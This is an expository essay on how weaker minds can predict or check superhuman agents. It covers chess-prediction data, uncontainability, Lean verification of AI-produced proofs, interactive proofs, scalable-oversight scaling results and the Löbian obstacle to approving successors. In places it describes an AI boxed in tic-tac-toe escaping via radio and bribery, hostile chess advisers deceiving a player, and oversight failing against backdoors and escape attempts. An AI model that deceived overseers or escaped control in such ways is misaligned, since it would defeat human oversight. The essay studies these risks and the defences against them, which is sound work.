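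The stronger players were also slightly easier to predict. Stockfish at depth 15 matched the moves of 1900-rated players about 5 percentage points more often than those of 1100-rated players. The lowest match rate for any Maia model, 46%, came from a model of 1900-rated players predicting 1100-rated ones. Skilled players choose good moves more often, and good moves are easier to predict than mistakes because there are many ways to go wrong.

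Newer models have improved slowly. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared several on 884,049 positions from Lichess.

| Model | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 52.0% |
| Allie (2025), with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | 57.1% |

Part of the gain probably comes from showing the model the preceding moves, which the versions of Maia and Maia-2 in this comparison did not see. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on adding search to such models, ranks Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves. In August, *Otter* (2026) reported 55.2% for a model that also uses the players' clocks and earlier moves, but on a different set of positions. It also quotes Maia-2's results as 51.7% for players rated up to 1600, 54.2% between 1600 and 2000, and 53.9% above 2000.

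No model is likely to predict close to 100% of players' moves. Tang and colleagues note that even the same player won't always make the same choice in the same position. Some of the remaining errors come from players' personal habits. According to *Matilda*, further training on one person's games raises Maia's match rate by 4 or 5 percentage points if at least 5,000 games are available, and a later method needs about 20.

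Maia is a poor substitute for a weaker player trying to predict a stronger one, because it has learned from millions of games by players as good as the one it is predicting. It is still useful as a baseline. Even the best predictors miss more than four in ten moves by ordinary players, so a club player who correctly predicts half of a grandmaster's moves can't conclude from her misses that the grandmaster is much stronger than she is.

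### Is surprise proportional to the gap?

Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. He proposes measuring surprise as Bayesian surprise, which compares the predictor's beliefs before and after she sees the agent's move.

Bayesian surprise can separate skill from noise where surprisal does not. In the queen sacrifice example, the club player gave the move a 5.45% chance whether Deep Blue or the random imitator was playing, so its surprisal is 4.2 bits either way. When Deep Blue plays it, her probability that the sacrifice is brilliant rises from 5% to 83%, a Bayesian surprise of about 2.9 bits. When the imitator plays it, her probability stays at 5% and the Bayesian surprise is zero.

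The chess data include only match rates, but these allow a rough test of the rule that surprise is proportional to the skill gap. If the rule held, equal players would never surprise each other, and doubling the gap would double the rate of disagreement. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared the favourite moves of different versions of each program on their test positions. The table shows how often the weakest version agreed with each of four stronger ones. Leela's numbers are internal ratings, which are not comparable with Lichess ratings, and Maia's are the ratings of the players each model learned from.

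| Weakest version | Agreement with stronger versions of the same program |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 48% with depth 5, 46% with depth 9, 46% with depth 11, 45% with depth 15 |
| Leela 1000 | 44% with 1600, 36% with 2200, 31% with 2700, 28% with 3200 |
| Maia 1100 | 79% with 1300, 74% with 1500, 69% with 1700, 65% with 1900 |

Disagreement grows with the gap, but much more slowly than the rule implies. The weakest version of Leela disagrees with a version 600 points stronger 56% of the time, and with one 2,200 points stronger only 72% of the time. Maia models 200 rating points apart disagree 21% of the time, and those 800 points apart disagree 35% of the time. For Stockfish at depth 1, an engine searching 5 plies is almost as hard to predict as one searching 15. Players far above the predictor are about equally hard to predict, because she already misses most of the moves she would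 miss at a larger gap.

Forced moves are one reason for this. Suppose ten of an agent's 40 moves in a game are the only legal move or an obvious recapture. Anyone who understands the game a little will predict those ten, so at least 25% of their predictions will be right, however good the agent is. Surprise also has an upper limit. In a position with 30 legal moves, a predictor can always keep her average surprise down to 4.9 bits by giving each move equal probability. If surprise kept growing in proportion to the gap, it would eventually pass that limit.

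Very strong players also tend to choose the same moves. Neighbouring versions of Leela agree more often as they get stronger, from 44% of the time for the versions rated 1000 and 1600 to 62% for those rated 2700 and 3200. We would expect this if both are getting closer to the best move. Maia and Leela also predict human moves better when one move is much better than the rest.

Strong players can disagree when several moves are about equally good. Leela 3200 and Stockfish at depth 15 chose the same move only 47% of the time. Stockfish at depth 15 agreed with Stockfish at depth 1 almost as often (45%) and with Stockfish at depth 11 much more often (69%). Differences in how the two programs work seem to matter at least as much as differences in strength, and a rule based only on the difference in intelligence ignores them. Such a rule also assumes that a single number can rank everyone, and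 the amateur-level program that beat KataGo shows that this is false even within Go.

A better rule for chess would be that surprise rises quickly with even a small skill gap, then levels off as the gap grows. How high it rises depends on how many reasonable moves the position offers and how similarly the two players think.

### Chess on the board and chess in a room

A domain is rich when it is too large or too little known for anyone to work out the best move in every situation. The wiki entry *rich domain* is stricter and requires a domain to be both too large to search and too poorly known for people to prove that some outcome is impossible. Chess meets only the first condition, because its rules are completely known. A reader of Arbital asked whether either condition should be enough. Size alone is enough to make moves hard to predict, since Deep Blue surprised people without breaking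 a rule, but knowing the rules matters a great deal for ruling out outcomes.

The distinction explains one of Yudkowsky's examples. A novice playing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, so its play is cognitively uncontainable for her. But she knows it won't knock the board over, because it can output only legal moves and no other action would help it win.

A human opponent in the same room has many more options. According to Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, he could, for example, annoy her, offer her candy to lose, drug her, bribe the referees or switch the pieces while she looks away. Her list of 30 legal moves no longer covers everything he might do, so a match rate or a figure in bits has no clear meaning.

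Tic-tac-toe also becomes a richer domain when it is played in the real world. Yudkowsky imagines an AI confined to the game that uses its own transistors as a radio, reaches the Internet, and pays a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the other player. The radio has a precedent, because an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, once made a clock circuit by turning transistors into a radio. *Rich domain* therefore ranks real-world tic-tac-toe above chess and Go on the board, and ranks human brains, the Internet and the world as a whole higher still.

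Having many options does not by itself give a smarter agent an advantage. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a domain is rich only if extra computing power keeps yielding improvements. Suppose a safe opens to one code in a trillion and gives no hint after a wrong guess. With ten guesses, a superhuman agent will almost certainly fail, as a child would, unless it can persuade the owner to reveal the code. We can predict this result even though we can't predict which codes the agent will try.

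### Solutions that the predictor would not recognise

Cognitive uncontainability is strong when the predictor would not recognise a winning strategy even if someone showed it to her in advance. Yudkowsky's example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He would understand a plan to run cool river water over surfaces in the rooms, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because it relies on facts he doesn't know. *Strong uncontainability*, which sets the example in the tenth century, lists some of those facts, including the relation between pressure and temperature and the way electricity can power a motor. Even if he imagined the exact blueprint, he would have no reason to think it would cool anything.

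The club player could list all of Deep Blue's legal moves, including the one it was about to play, though she might give that move too low a probability. The medieval forecaster's list, however, does not include air conditioning. If he gives 60% to building houses in cooler places and 40% to running water through the rooms, air conditioning has a probability of zero and his surprise is infinite. If he had kept 10% for methods he had not thought of, his surprise would have been log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

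A forecaster in a rich domain should therefore always keep some probability for "something not on my list". She can estimate how much by checking how often the answers to similar problems were missing from her earlier lists. This works only if the agent resembles those she has already met. If it is much more capable, her estimate will be too low.

### What known domains rule out

People disagree about how widely strong uncontainability applies. Arbital's arguments for limits rely on well-understood domains such as chemistry, where ordinary reagents can't turn lead into gold. People can trust that limit because they know how the rules of chemistry follow from the behaviour of molecules.

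The opposing argument is historical. People in the tenth century could not have guessed what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although both had the same kind of brain. *Strong uncontainability* questions whether the present generation is the first to know the true laws of the universe.

The historical record is more mixed than this suggests. A tenth-century cook could have correctly predicted that people would still need to eat a thousand years later. Medieval alchemists who hoped to turn lead into gold by chemical means overestimated what later chemists could do. People of that time also had nothing like modern measurements to support their beliefs about heat or metals. The historical argument is a good reason to doubt limits that rest only on nobody having found a way round them, but a weaker reason to doubt limits that follow from laws people have tested many times in many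 ways.

The case of lead also shows that limits must be stated carefully. A particle accelerator can turn lead into gold by knocking three protons out of the nucleus, so the claim that no agent, however clever, could make gold from lead is true only if the agent is limited to chemical reagents.

A second argument for limits uses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe seems large and old enough for alien civilisations to have reached us, yet nobody has seen any. If faster-than-light travel were possible, their absence would be even harder to explain, so their absence is some evidence that no agent, however clever, can travel that way. The evidence is weak because there may be no aliens.

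Human psychology is at the other extreme. Nobody has a list of the sentences that could change a given person's mind, or a law for working out which decisions no sentence could produce. Any AI that exchanges text with people therefore acts in a poorly understood domain, even if it runs on a sealed computer.

*Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether restricting an AI's outputs could keep human psychology out of its domain. Suppose an AI may only answer yes or no to questions that its operators choose. Twenty answers give about a million possible sequences, each of which conveys little to the person reading it, while a page of free text has more possible versions than anyone could list. But yes-or-no answers could still cause harm if the operators use them to design a machine, because the machine will act in the open world and the operators may not understand what it does. The entry does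 not settle whether the best achievable confidence in such a restriction is closer to 20% or 80%.

### Why "it could do anything" does not follow

*Advanced agent properties* supports the conclusion that people may be unable to set a low upper limit on how well a strongly uncontainable agent will do. This does not mean that a sufficiently clever agent could do anything, since a limit can exist even if people cannot find it. The medieval forecaster could not have said how cool a house would get, but no air conditioner can cool a room without giving off heat somewhere else.

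The conclusion also treats being unable to rule out any one of several outcomes as evidence that all of them could happen together. A novice may be unable to rule out any of a chess program's 30 legal moves, but the program will play only one. Similarly, a forecaster who can't rule out that an AI will find a way to persuade her, break into a network or invent a new material has not shown that it can do all three. Each task requires different options and knowledge, and an AI may be far ahead of people in one domain and behind them in another. An Arbital reader made a related complaint that its pages on AI often moved between extremely powerful systems and systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

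"It could do anything" is also a bad forecast if taken literally. It treats every outcome as equally likely, as if the agent had no goal. An observer who forecast Kasparov's games this way would have no reason to expect him to win.

What a forecaster can confidently predict depends on the domain in which the agent acts. If a chess program can also send messages, a forecaster who checks that it plays only legal moves learns nothing about what it might write.

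## Understanding or checking a superhuman move after it is made

Someone who can't predict a move may still be able to judge it once the other player has made it. A person can have some of the following abilities without the others: finding the move herself, recognising it as good when shown it, understanding it after seeing how it turned out, and confirming that it works without understanding why.

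In Yudkowsky's example of strong uncontainability, the eleventh-century householder lacks the first two abilities. But if someone ran the air conditioner in his bedroom, he would feel within minutes that it worked, and with a patient teacher he might understand it.

The copying argument shows that a weaker chess player can't always find the stronger player's move. It also shows that she can't always recognise the best move when she sees it. If she could, she would be able to check all 30 legal moves, pick out the best one and play as well as her opponent. Mathematicians can't search for proofs this way, because there are far too many possible proofs to check one by one. A mathematician may recognise every correct proof she is shown and still never find one herself.

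### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by dividing it by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. No known method lets an ordinary computer factor a well-chosen number of many hundreds of digits in a reasonable time, but it can multiply the factors almost instantly. It could therefore check factors found by a quantum computer. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (2021) uses this example to show how a weaker machine can test a stronger one.

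In chess, the work saved by checking a move instead of finding it depends on how much the checker sees. Suppose White can force checkmate in three moves, and each side always has 30 legal moves. White moves three times and Black twice, so there are 30⁵ possible lines.

| What the checker has | Lines to examine |
|---|---|
| Only the position | About 24 million |
| White's first move | 810,000 |
| White's answer to everything Black can do | 900 |

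A spectator who sees only the first move still has to do most of the work of understanding or checking it. A superhuman player normally shows only its moves, and in most positions it has a better estimate of its chances than she does but no forced win.

A mathematical proof is more like White's complete set of answers, because it is supposed to contain every step. But mathematicians leave out steps they find obvious, and readers have to fill them in. Proofs written in Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s, have no such gaps. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that several versions of the kernel exist in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

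A person can run this check without knowing what the proof is about. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes checking every Lean proof that OpenAI released in October 2026, and says he understood none of them. A human still needs to read the statement at the top, because the kernel doesn't check whether it is the theorem people care about. Reading statements is much less work than reading proofs. For a batch of OpenAI results from August 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counted twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

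### Questioning a stronger prover

A checker who can ask questions can sometimes manage without a written proof. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a strong prover whom she doesn't trust. In a standard example, the verifier can't tell red from green, and the prover claims that two otherwise identical wallets have different colours.

1. The verifier holds one wallet in each hand, and the prover says which is red.
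2. She puts them behind her back and either swaps them or doesn't, choosing at random.
3. She shows them again, and the prover has to say which is red now.
4. They repeat this as often as she likes.

If the wallets were the same colour, the prover could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. So the verifier can become as sure as she wants that the wallets differ, though she still doesn't know what red looks like.

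The method also works on problems that are far too hard for the verifier to solve alone. Suppose the prover claims to know how many combinations of true and false satisfy a long logical formula. The verifier asks about a randomly simplified version of the formula, then a simpler one, until the formula is short enough for her to count the combinations herself. A prover who lied at the start has to keep lying to stay consistent, and the verifier's final count will almost certainly expose the lie.

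*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* proposes using interactive proofs to establish an AI's safety, as an answer to Yampolskiy's proof that people can't predict a superintelligence. The answer is reasonable but limited. The verifier never has to be as capable as the prover, but she needs an exact property to check, such as a wallet's colour or the number of solutions to a formula, and the paper concedes that the field has no precise definition of "safety".

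### Move 37

Go professionals had to judge a superhuman move without any such method in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone further from the edge than professionals normally would. DeepMind reported that the part of the program trained on human games assigned a probability of about 1 in 10,000 to a person playing there, a surprise of about 13 bits.

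Some commentators first took it for a mistake. They could have listed it as a legal move, but they could not recognise it as good. Opinion changed as the stone proved useful later in the game, and Fan Hui, the European champion, called the move beautiful. AlphaGo won the game and took the match 4–1.

AlphaGo's win is weaker evidence than it seems that move 37 was good, because a strong player can win despite a poor move. In the fourth game, AlphaGo replied badly to an unexpected move by Lee and lost, so spectators would have been wrong to assume that all its moves were deep. The best check on move 37 is to have a stronger program compare it with the alternatives, but people would then be relying on that program's superhuman evaluation instead of AlphaGo's.

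### Learning from superhuman games

In 2025, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that they had tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a superhuman DeepMind program that had learned chess only by playing against itself. They looked inside its network for patterns that distinguished the line of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games and a weaker version of the program played better after training on examples of it.

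Four leading grandmasters then solved a set of puzzles based on these ideas, studied how AlphaZero would have played the same positions, and solved new puzzles that used the same ideas. All four did better on the second set. The study had so few people and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the type of puzzle. Schut and colleagues had thrown out every idea that the weaker program couldn't learn, so the result shows that some of AlphaZero's chess can be taught, but not how much.

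Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to compare 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021 with the program's own choices. The players' decisions became clearly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also more often made moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and the quality of those moves improved.

The professionals probably learned a good deal, but their better moves don't prove that they understand the game better. A player can memorise an opening that a program recommends and play it well until her opponent leaves the memorised line. The measure also inherits any blind spots in the program that scored the moves, and KataGo's losses to an amateur-level opponent showed that superhuman Go programs have some.

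### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A much larger test has since come from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, produced largely by a model it had not released. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI claimed complete solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and solutions to special cases for another 27%.

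About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. The others depended on human readers, and errors came to light within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction used by the other two. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, some to repair proofs or correct claims. Leech and colleagues call such repairs normal for frontier research. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), his concern was with the results without a Lean proof.

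Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is only about 2%, but that was the count after a day, and finding errors requires specialists. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, went through 30 manuscripts in his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof. There was also reason to expect more mistakes, because on a test of ten research problems four months earlier, the best AI model had got six or seven "basically right" (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*).

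Human papers contain mistakes as well. The startup Axiom Math translated into Lean the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Unlike a human referee, Lean doesn't get tired when checking a long proof.

### What a Lean proof leaves open

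Lean's kernel would catch a sign error like the one in the withdrawn manuscripts, but it does not check whether a formal statement matches the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had done this check. The risk of a mismatch is small when the statement is short and uses standard definitions. The formal statement of OpenAI's most famous result, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, is nine lines long and uses the definition in Lean's standard library, which leaves little room for trickery.

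A formal proof may also differ from the written one. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team later showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI suggested that its models may have found two different proofs, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported. The problem was probably solved, but reading the paper would not have explained why the Lean proof worked.

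A correct theorem can also be less significant than its announcement suggests. In October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, exists as a consistent mathematical object. Five outside physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem and said they were satisfied. They also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. When the material became public, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit disputed OpenAI's account of it in his blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. OpenAI had described a related result as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. Woit answered that the result lacked the Higgs field and so had nothing to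 do with the Standard Model. Settling that dispute takes someone who understands physics, because Lean checks only whether the proof is valid.

### Correct and not yet understood

One of the October manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture and comes with a Lean proof. The conjecture implies that for many problems, no fast algorithm can approximate the answer even slightly better than known ones do. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for much of her career, spent the first evening trying to read the paper. Her husband published her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She found a strange new construction, "some alien craziness", and irrelevant citations. She made progress by asking GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's public model, for two properties of the construction, which it worked out by combining claims from all over the paper. Aaronson wrote that humans seemed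 to have understood almost none of the proofs yet.

Part of the trouble was bad writing. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee described a colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor. His objection was to the writing, so it doesn't show that the mathematics was wrong. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about the release, and it called at least one high-profile result "a serious hallucination". That was a judgment about the mathematics, but a weaker judge may call a proof false because it can't follow it.

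Experts got much further with the partial Riemann result. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all have real part exactly 1/2. Nobody had been able to exclude zeros with real part above any fixed boundary below 1, and one manuscript sets such a boundary at 7/8. A second manuscript aims for 11/12, which is easier to prove, and OpenAI had people edit it for readability. According to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, the mathematician Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, believed the second manuscript correct by late October. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that, unlike other recent AI proofs, this one had been "unpacked by human experts". Familiar methods and human editing may well have mattered more to the experts' progress than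 how hard the result was to find, though one case can't establish that.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the full hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He released 17 million lines of Lean and no ordinary paper. Within a day, independent mathematicians had run several proof-checkers on the code, and these found all the steps valid. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof could be wrong only if all of these programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That leaves out the possibility that the formal statement is faulty, but people can read that part.

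Mathematicians could therefore be almost certain that the hypothesis was true while, as Buzzard put it, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes the Fields medallist Terence Tao as saying "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that something counts as a proof only if people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it. By that definition Alpöge's code is not a proof, but it is an excellent reason to believe the hypothesis.

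The code soon became much shorter. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that later versions had 300,000 and then 76,000 lines, and that some Fields medallists were starting to understand the argument. Someone who read a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to finish the original and less than four weeks to finish the shortest version. A person can read code without understanding it, and programmers often shorten code by making it denser, but much of the original length evidently had nothing to do with the difficulty of the idea.

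### Moves that nobody can settle on the spot

Unlike the truth of a theorem, the value of most actions depends on what happens next. If Deep Blue reached a winning position and a club player took over, she might lose because she lacked the skill to win from there. Her loss would be misleading evidence that Deep Blue's earlier moves were bad.

The checker may also lack information that the agent has. Suppose an AI adviser notices signs of fraud in thousands of shipping records, so it tells an investor to sell her shares in a healthy-looking company. The advice looks foolish based on the published accounts. If the adviser explains its reasoning, she can look at the records but may not be able to tell whether the pattern in them is real.

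Some harm appears only after a plan has passed every test. Builders who used asbestos could confirm at once that it resisted fire, but the cancers it caused appeared decades later. Testing its fire resistance could not have revealed them.

Explanations help with all these difficulties, provided the checker can tell a true explanation from a false one. If the agent wants her approval more than it wants her to understand, it will look for the explanation she will find most convincing.

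### Chess advisers who may be lying

Chess offers an easy way to study that problem. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving a player an AI adviser, or "oracle", much stronger than she is. A random draw decides whether the adviser's goal is for her to win or to lose, and she knows the odds but not the outcome of the draw. The researchers would first train AI programs in all the roles, then let people take the player's place. To show whether the advice influences her, the player would choose a move before hearing it, and could then keep that move or switch to one the adviser suggested.

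Sometimes she should follow advice she can't judge. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and the adviser knows which. She has a 10% chance of guessing right on her own. If there is a 20% chance that the adviser is friendly, following the advice doubles her chances, even though it will probably mislead her. The same reasoning applies when she is about to lose a chess game anyway. Miller and colleagues were more interested in positions where she has something to lose, and wanted to know how likely it must be that the adviser is friendly before she should listen at all.

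A hostile adviser needs moves that look good to the player and fail several moves later, because she would stop listening if it suggested obviously terrible ones. It may also have to give good advice for a while to win her trust, at the risk of leaving her in a position she can win alone. A friendly adviser may have to choose a weaker move that she will accept, because the strongest move may look bizarre. Databases hold perfect play for every ending with at most six pieces, and some of those moves look strange even to grandmasters. The friendly adviser can't prove its good intentions by talking, because a hostile one could say the same things.

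Miller and colleagues proposed a design but reported no results. In late 2023, members of LessWrong tried a version with people in every role, in which a weak player took advice from several stronger ones, some of whom were secretly working against him. They played only a handful of games, too few to measure how well he could tell the honest advisers from the dishonest ones.

### How a weaker judge's success falls

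Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the skill gap affects oversight when the judges are language models. They had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games and gave the players Elo ratings, as in chess. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the stronger system was 400 points ahead in general ability, a gap at which the weaker of two chess players scores about 9% of the points.

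| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate, in which a judge hears two sides of a question | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden traitors | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor planted in computer code | 10.0% |
| A wargame about an AI trying to escape control | 9.4% |

These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Oversight succeeds even less often as the gap in capability widens.

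The results also differed between games. A judge in a debate can use each side's objections to the other, while an overseer looking for a backdoor gets no help from whoever planted it. But the numbers come from models fitted to particular games and from systems available in 2025, so they don't show how a human expert would do against a much stronger AI. These judges also had nothing like Lean's kernel, which checks a proof the same way whether a student or a superintelligence wrote it.

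### Whether human understanding has a ceiling

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any mind can, so no strategy could stay beyond them forever. A machine may think faster or remember more, but people can make up for this with time, notes and computers of their own. If he is right, Vinge's goldfish is the wrong comparison for people faced with a superintelligence, because no amount of time would help the goldfish.

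The record so far gives Deutsch some support. Professionals came to appreciate move 37, grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas, and people started to understand the Riemann proof within weeks. But in all of these examples, AI systems were working on problems that people had long studied, and each success shows only that people could understand that one idea.

Other cases have gone unexplained for much longer. Mathematicians have had a computer-assisted proof since 1976 that four colours are enough for any flat map, but Tao points out that there is still no conceptually clear one. His remark appears in HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, a Japanese summary of interviews recorded before Alpöge's announcement. In the same interviews, the mathematician Daniel Litt distinguishes proofs that people can't follow because they are poorly explained from proofs too complex to read in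 a lifetime. Better writing can fix the first kind. For the second, Deutsch could reply that many people can divide the work, or that someone may find a shorter proof, but he can't promise that either will happen by a given date.

Deutsch's claim could therefore be true even if people could not understand some strategies in the time available. Mathematicians can spend years on the Riemann proof because the delay does no harm. An operator who has to approve an AI's plan by Friday needs either to understand it by then or to have a way to confirm that it is safe without understanding it.

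AI may shorten the wait. The physicist Adam Brown, who was also interviewed, hopes that AI will become better than people at explaining proofs as well as finding them, and Moshkovitz was already using Astra this way on the first evening. A mathematician can rely on these explanations with little risk when the result has a Lean proof, because a bad explanation won't make the theorem false. The operator has no such protection if only the system that proposed the plan can explain it.

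## Approving a successor whose choices cannot be listed in advance

An operator can read an AI's plan before approving it, but someone approving a new AI can't read its choices, because it hasn't made them yet and they will depend on situations that haven't come up. If the AI is more capable than its builder, Vinge's Principle means that she can't predict those choices either. Arbital treats this as a constraint on design, because whoever approves a more capable successor has to do so without knowing exactly what it will perceive, think or do.

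The builder may itself be an AI. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, thought that people would probably create a superintelligence indirectly, by building a generally intelligent system that then created one or rewrote itself into one. What the final system does would then depend on how well the first one judged its own changes. This would require Vingean reflection, which means reasoning about a smarter agent, often one's own successor, without knowing its exact choices.

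People do this on a small scale. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. She can't know in advance what she will think, because knowing it would mean she had already thought it. She takes the minute because she expects her later thoughts to aim at winning.

### From Deep Blue to an artificial general

Deep Blue's programmers faced an easy version of the problem. Because they had written its search, they knew that in every position it would play the move the search rated highest, and that the ratings estimated its chances of winning. They could know this without listing its moves in advance. This knowledge did not guarantee a win, since a rating could be wrong, so they also needed evidence from actual games.

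Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an artificial general that runs a whole war. Existing methods of proving things about programs could ensure that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Doing the same for the general is a different problem, because it would have far more freedom and could invent strategies that nobody expected. The drone's program can also check each shot against the rules before firing, but no quick test can show whether an order will help to win the war, because that depends on everything that happens afterwards.

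### The builder's proof

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formalized a version of the problem in a 2013 paper, which they announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. In the simplest case, their agents act only on proofs.

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam, and its goal is that the reservoir never overflows. Before it moves a gate, it must prove, from its model of the river, that the action is safe. Building a successor is also an action, so it needs a proof for that too. It can't work out what the successor would do in every situation and check each action, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter than it is. It therefore has to prove a general statement:

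for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b is safe.

Arbital describes this as letting the successor's actions appear only inside quantifiers, the parts of a logical statement that mean "for every" or "there is some". The letter b stands for any action, and the builder doesn't need to know which one the successor will choose.

If the successor follows the same rule as the builder, the proof looks short.

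1. Suppose the successor takes action b.
2. It takes only actions that it has proved safe, so it has a proof that b is safe.
3. Whatever the successor proves is true.
4. So b is safe.

An agent that can complete this proof can approve a successor like itself, which can approve another, and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called such agents "tiling" because the same design, with similar goals, repeats across generations like tiles on a floor.

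Step 3 is the difficult one. The successor uses the same axioms and rules of logic as the builder, so to assert step 3 the builder has to prove that everything provable in its own logic is true.

### The Löbian obstacle

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. An inconsistent system is useless to the dam controller because in standard logic it proves every statement it can express, including that every action is safe and that every action is dangerous.

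No consistent system that can handle basic arithmetic can prove that whatever it proves is true. *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach, 2026) gives a short derivation, which builds on a result from the 1930s. Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system S, a sentence G that is true exactly when S does not prove G.

1. S proves that G is true exactly when S does not prove G.
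2. So S proves "if S proves G, then G is false".
3. Suppose S also proves that whatever it proves is true. Then it proves "if S proves G, then G is true".
4. G can't be both true and false, so S proves "S does not prove G".
5. By step 1, this is equivalent to G, so S has now proved G.
6. S can check its own proofs, so it also proves "S proves G", which contradicts step 4.

Any system that vouches for all its own proofs is therefore inconsistent.

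The dam controller might try to claim less. It doesn't need to vouch for every proof in mathematics, only for proofs about its successor's actions, such as "opening gate 3 is safe". Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that this doesn't help. As Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, state it, if a system can prove that a proof of P would imply P, then it can prove P. In symbols, with □ meaning "it is provable that":

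□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be "opening gate 3 is safe". If the controller can prove that its successor's proof of P would be correct, then it can prove P without the successor. If it can do this for every action the successor might take, it can prove that they are all safe, which is false, because keeping all the gates shut in a flood is dangerous.

Soares and Fallenstein summarise how people would like an agent to be able to reason about its successor: the successor thinks as I do, my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound too. Because of the Löbian obstacle, an agent that can act only on proofs cannot use this argument about a successor with the same logic, even when the conclusion is true.

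The successor may be safe despite this obstacle, and people outside the system can still trust it. Mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic prove only truths, even though the axioms can't prove this about themselves. That confidence comes from understanding what the axioms mean, and the dam controller has no rule that lets it act on such confidence.

### Partial ways round it, and what they cost

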